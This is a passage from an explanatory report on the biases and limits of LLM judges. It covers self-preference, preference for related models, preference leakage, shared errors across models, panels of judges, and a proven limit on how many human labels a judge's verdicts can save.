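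P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

with the same better answer as the competitor both times. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and other models' wrong answers 37% of the time, only 3 points can be due to self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control. On average, it explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests:

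| Judge | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing, though it looks the most biased of the three in the first column. The largest picked its own worse answer less than half as often, but more than half of those picks were excess. A better judge may therefore make fewer mistakes of this kind, with a larger share of them coming from self-preference.

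The control matches the two answers on whether they are worse than the competitor, but they may contain different mistakes. The judge may be able to catch the other model's mistake but not its own, so some of the excess could still come from ignorance. A stricter test would use another model's answer with the same mistake.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, has the same problem. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did, and seven of the eight still did so without the ranking criteria. Revealing who had written each answer *reduced* the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names isn't much of a safeguard. But a judge that is wrong about a drug's side effects will rank its own answer too highly for that reason alone.

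Other studies find no clear effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated selections that models had made. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections the most, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After the researchers accounted for quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, no significant self-preference remained, though the judges varied a lot.

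### Own work against better human work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is more worrying than the results for small open models, because the six included some of the strongest models available.

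This may be a preference for language models' writing in general, though, rather than for the judge's own. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose products and academic papers described by a language model over ones described by a person. A judge with that tendency would prefer its own report to a person's even if it didn't favor its own writing over other models'. Telling the two apart would require a third report of similar quality, written by an unrelated model.

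Arunkumar V's study of refusals under fixed rules offers a counter-example. Leaving out the explanations that a judge had written itself changed its AUROC by at most 0.005. This suggests that the overall result doesn't depend much on judges rating their own explanations, but it's a weak test of self-preference. Twenty models wrote explanations, and if one explanation in 20 was the judge's own, just under 10% of the pairs behind the AUROC included one of its own texts. The AUROC on those pairs could differ from the AUROC on the rest by 0.05 without changing the overall AUROC by more than 0.005.

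### Preference for related models

Testing for family preference means keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of older open models. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families in both presentation orders, and no judge saw its own answers. "Support" is the share of comparisons that a family won, with ties counting half.

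| Family of the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

All four families scored between 3 and 8 points higher with their own judge than with the other judges. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the others can hide or exaggerate this bias, because the families' answers differ in quality. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them only 0.421. Yi's own judge gave them 0.497, close to the 0.501 it gave the other families on average, so it looks unbiased on that comparison. Qwen's judge seems to favour Qwen by 16 points, but about half of that is because Qwen's answers were good.

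Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable per token to the judges, and accounting for predictability cut the measured family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity is the cause. The judges were also inconsistent, changing their verdict in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

*Preference leakage* is a less obvious version of the problem, because the explainer and the judge can look unrelated. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. The larger models then judged these "students" against each other. For each student, the researchers took the win rate that its own teacher gave it and the average of the rates from both teachers:

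leakage score = average over both students of (own teacher's rate − average rate) / average rate

If each teacher prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. GPT-4o and Gemini had a score of 23.6%, so if the students were equally good, each teacher would pick its own student about 62% of the time.

The score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

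| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero. Perhaps neither model leaks, but the score only measures how much the two judges differ. If both judges are biased toward the same style, each could overrate both students and the score would still be zero.

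When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing, so they weren't favouring students they recognised. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had left a detectable trace. Part of that trace seems to be style and format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove either one, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths questions, which suggests that checking a figure in a loan letter is safer than rating the letter's overall quality.

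The training method also matters. When the teachers only supplied preferences between pairs of answers, the score was 5.2%. A developer who wants to avoid the problem needs to know where an explainer's training data came from, but most companies don't disclose this.

### Wrong in the same places

Unrelated models can make the same mistakes. Ding measured this for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. For the questions that two models both got wrong, Ding compared how often they gave the same wrong answer with how often that would happen by chance. The chance figures account for the models' tendencies, such as avoiding option D.

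| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be chance. Some of the supposed errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and on one of those they all chose D where the key has B.

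*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* finds the same pattern with judges. The researchers took 84 of the most confident errors of the decision model Jev and checked how three language models from different companies had judged the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's mistake, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. The expected rate is based on how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and correct label. For a second decision model, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with an expected 47.9%.

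More reasoning didn't help. At high reasoning effort, the language models repeated 97.2% of Jev's errors, and each company's higher-priced model repeated nearly the same share. Human disagreement may explain some of this, since the raters were split on 62 of the 72 texts that had several ratings. Perhaps the judges all read the criteria the way some of the raters did.

Better models may not solve the problem either. The paper cites research on more than 350 models, which found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had developed them.

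### What a panel gains

If three judges each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all miss the same flaws, the panel still misses 20%, the same as a single judge.

Real panels are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of flaws are invisible to all three judges, and each judge independently misses one in nine of the rest, so that its total miss rate is still 20%. All three then miss

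0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%

of flaws. A hundred such judges would still miss 10%.

Shared misses make unanimous approval much weaker evidence that an explanation is sound. Suppose 10% of explanations are flawed and each judge independently raises false alarms on 10% of sound ones. If the judges' misses were also independent, 0.12% of the unanimously approved explanations would be flawed. With the partly shared misses, 1.5% would be. A lender who assumed independence would expect about one in 800 unanimously approved letters to be flawed, when the actual rate would be about one in 66.

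Rejecting an explanation on a single objection also adds false alarms, as it does with a set of prompts. Here, the panel wrongly rejects up to 27% of sound explanations. Requiring two objections lowers this to 2.8%, but the panel then misses 10.4% of flaws, even if all the misses are independent.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, pooling the judges' verdicts never significantly beat the most accurate single judge. Before paying for a panel, a developer should run all the judges on the same labelled flaws and count the flaws that all of them miss. If that count is close to the number the best judge misses, the money would be better spent on evidence the judges don't have, such as the payment record.

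### When agreement is a sign of correctness

Agreement among a model's answers is still some evidence that they are right. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. Each question had 50 answers from the same model. In every comparison, the most common answer tended to be right more often when the answers agreed more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

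Agreement among a model's answers was the weakest sign of correctness for the largest model. In 77% of cases on GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36% of such cases, though its overall accuracy was about the same. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though participants had written their own prompts.

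Ding recommends using agreement to save computation rather than to certify answers. Stopping once the answers agreed cut the number of samples by 60% with no loss of accuracy. For explanations, disagreement may be more useful. If two judges from different companies give opposite verdicts on the same yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, and a person should check.

### How many human labels a judge can save

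A developer can use a few human labels to correct the biases in a judge's many verdicts, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human labelling this can save.

Suppose a lender wants to know what share b of an explainer's letters are sound. Experts label n letters chosen at random, and the judge gives a verdict on as many letters as the lender likes. Labels and verdicts are both either 1 (sound) or 0 (flawed). A standard estimate is

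average verdict on the unlabelled letters + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled ones

The second term removes the judge's bias. The PPI++ method from Fiedler's study also adjusts how much weight the verdicts get. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this setting, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) is more precise than the version with the best weight. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels, n labels combined with the judge are worth at most

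n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without it.

The main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the explainer is right (0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b). Then ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels, however many verdicts it gives.

A short argument shows where the ½ comes from:

1. Try to guess from the verdict whether a letter is sound. There are only four rules: follow the verdict, reverse it, always guess "sound", or always guess "flawed". Under the theorem's assumption, each rule is wrong for at least a share 1 − b of the letters.
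2. Among letters with the same verdict, let a share π be sound. The variance of their labels is π(1 − π), which is at least half of the smaller of π and 1 − π. That smaller number is the error rate of the best guess for those letters.
3. Averaged over both verdicts, the variance that remains is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
4. Without the judge, the variance is b(1 − b), which is at most 1 − b. So the verdicts remove at most half of it, and halving the variance is worth the same as doubling the labels.

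If 10% of letters are flawed, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound letters agrees with the experts 89% of the time. That is just below b, which is 90%, so the theorem applies. With ρ² at 0.31, 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as about 291 labels alone. The interval around the estimated share of flawed letters narrows from ±4.2 percentage points to about ±3.4.

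In Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice exam questions and MT-Bench, the best possible gain was also usually below a factor of two. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

The assumption compares the percentage of the explainer's letters that are sound with the percentage on which the judge agrees with the experts, not the two models' general ability. If 98% of an explainer's letters are sound, a judge has to agree with the experts on more than 98% of them to avoid the limit, so the limit is hardest to avoid when the explainer is good.

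A judge can get past the factor-of-two limit if its task is much easier than the explainer's, for example because it has a reference or can run code. A more general version of the theorem covers judges that make fewer mistakes than the explainer. If the judge makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. Graded scores helped a little in the tests, but the factor-of-two limit still applies to them under a similar assumption. Choosing which letters to label, instead of drawing them at random, might also save more labels, though the researchers found that it rarely did for strong models.

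A developer could also give up on an unbiased estimate and reuse error rates measured on an earlier explainer. This takes fewer labels, but in Fiedler's comparison it put the better model 33 points behind.

The theorem limits only how precisely a judge can help measure the share of flawed letters. The same judge saves only a modest number of labels, but it still finds 80 of every 100 flawed letters, which may matter much more to a lender who wants to fix letters before sending them.
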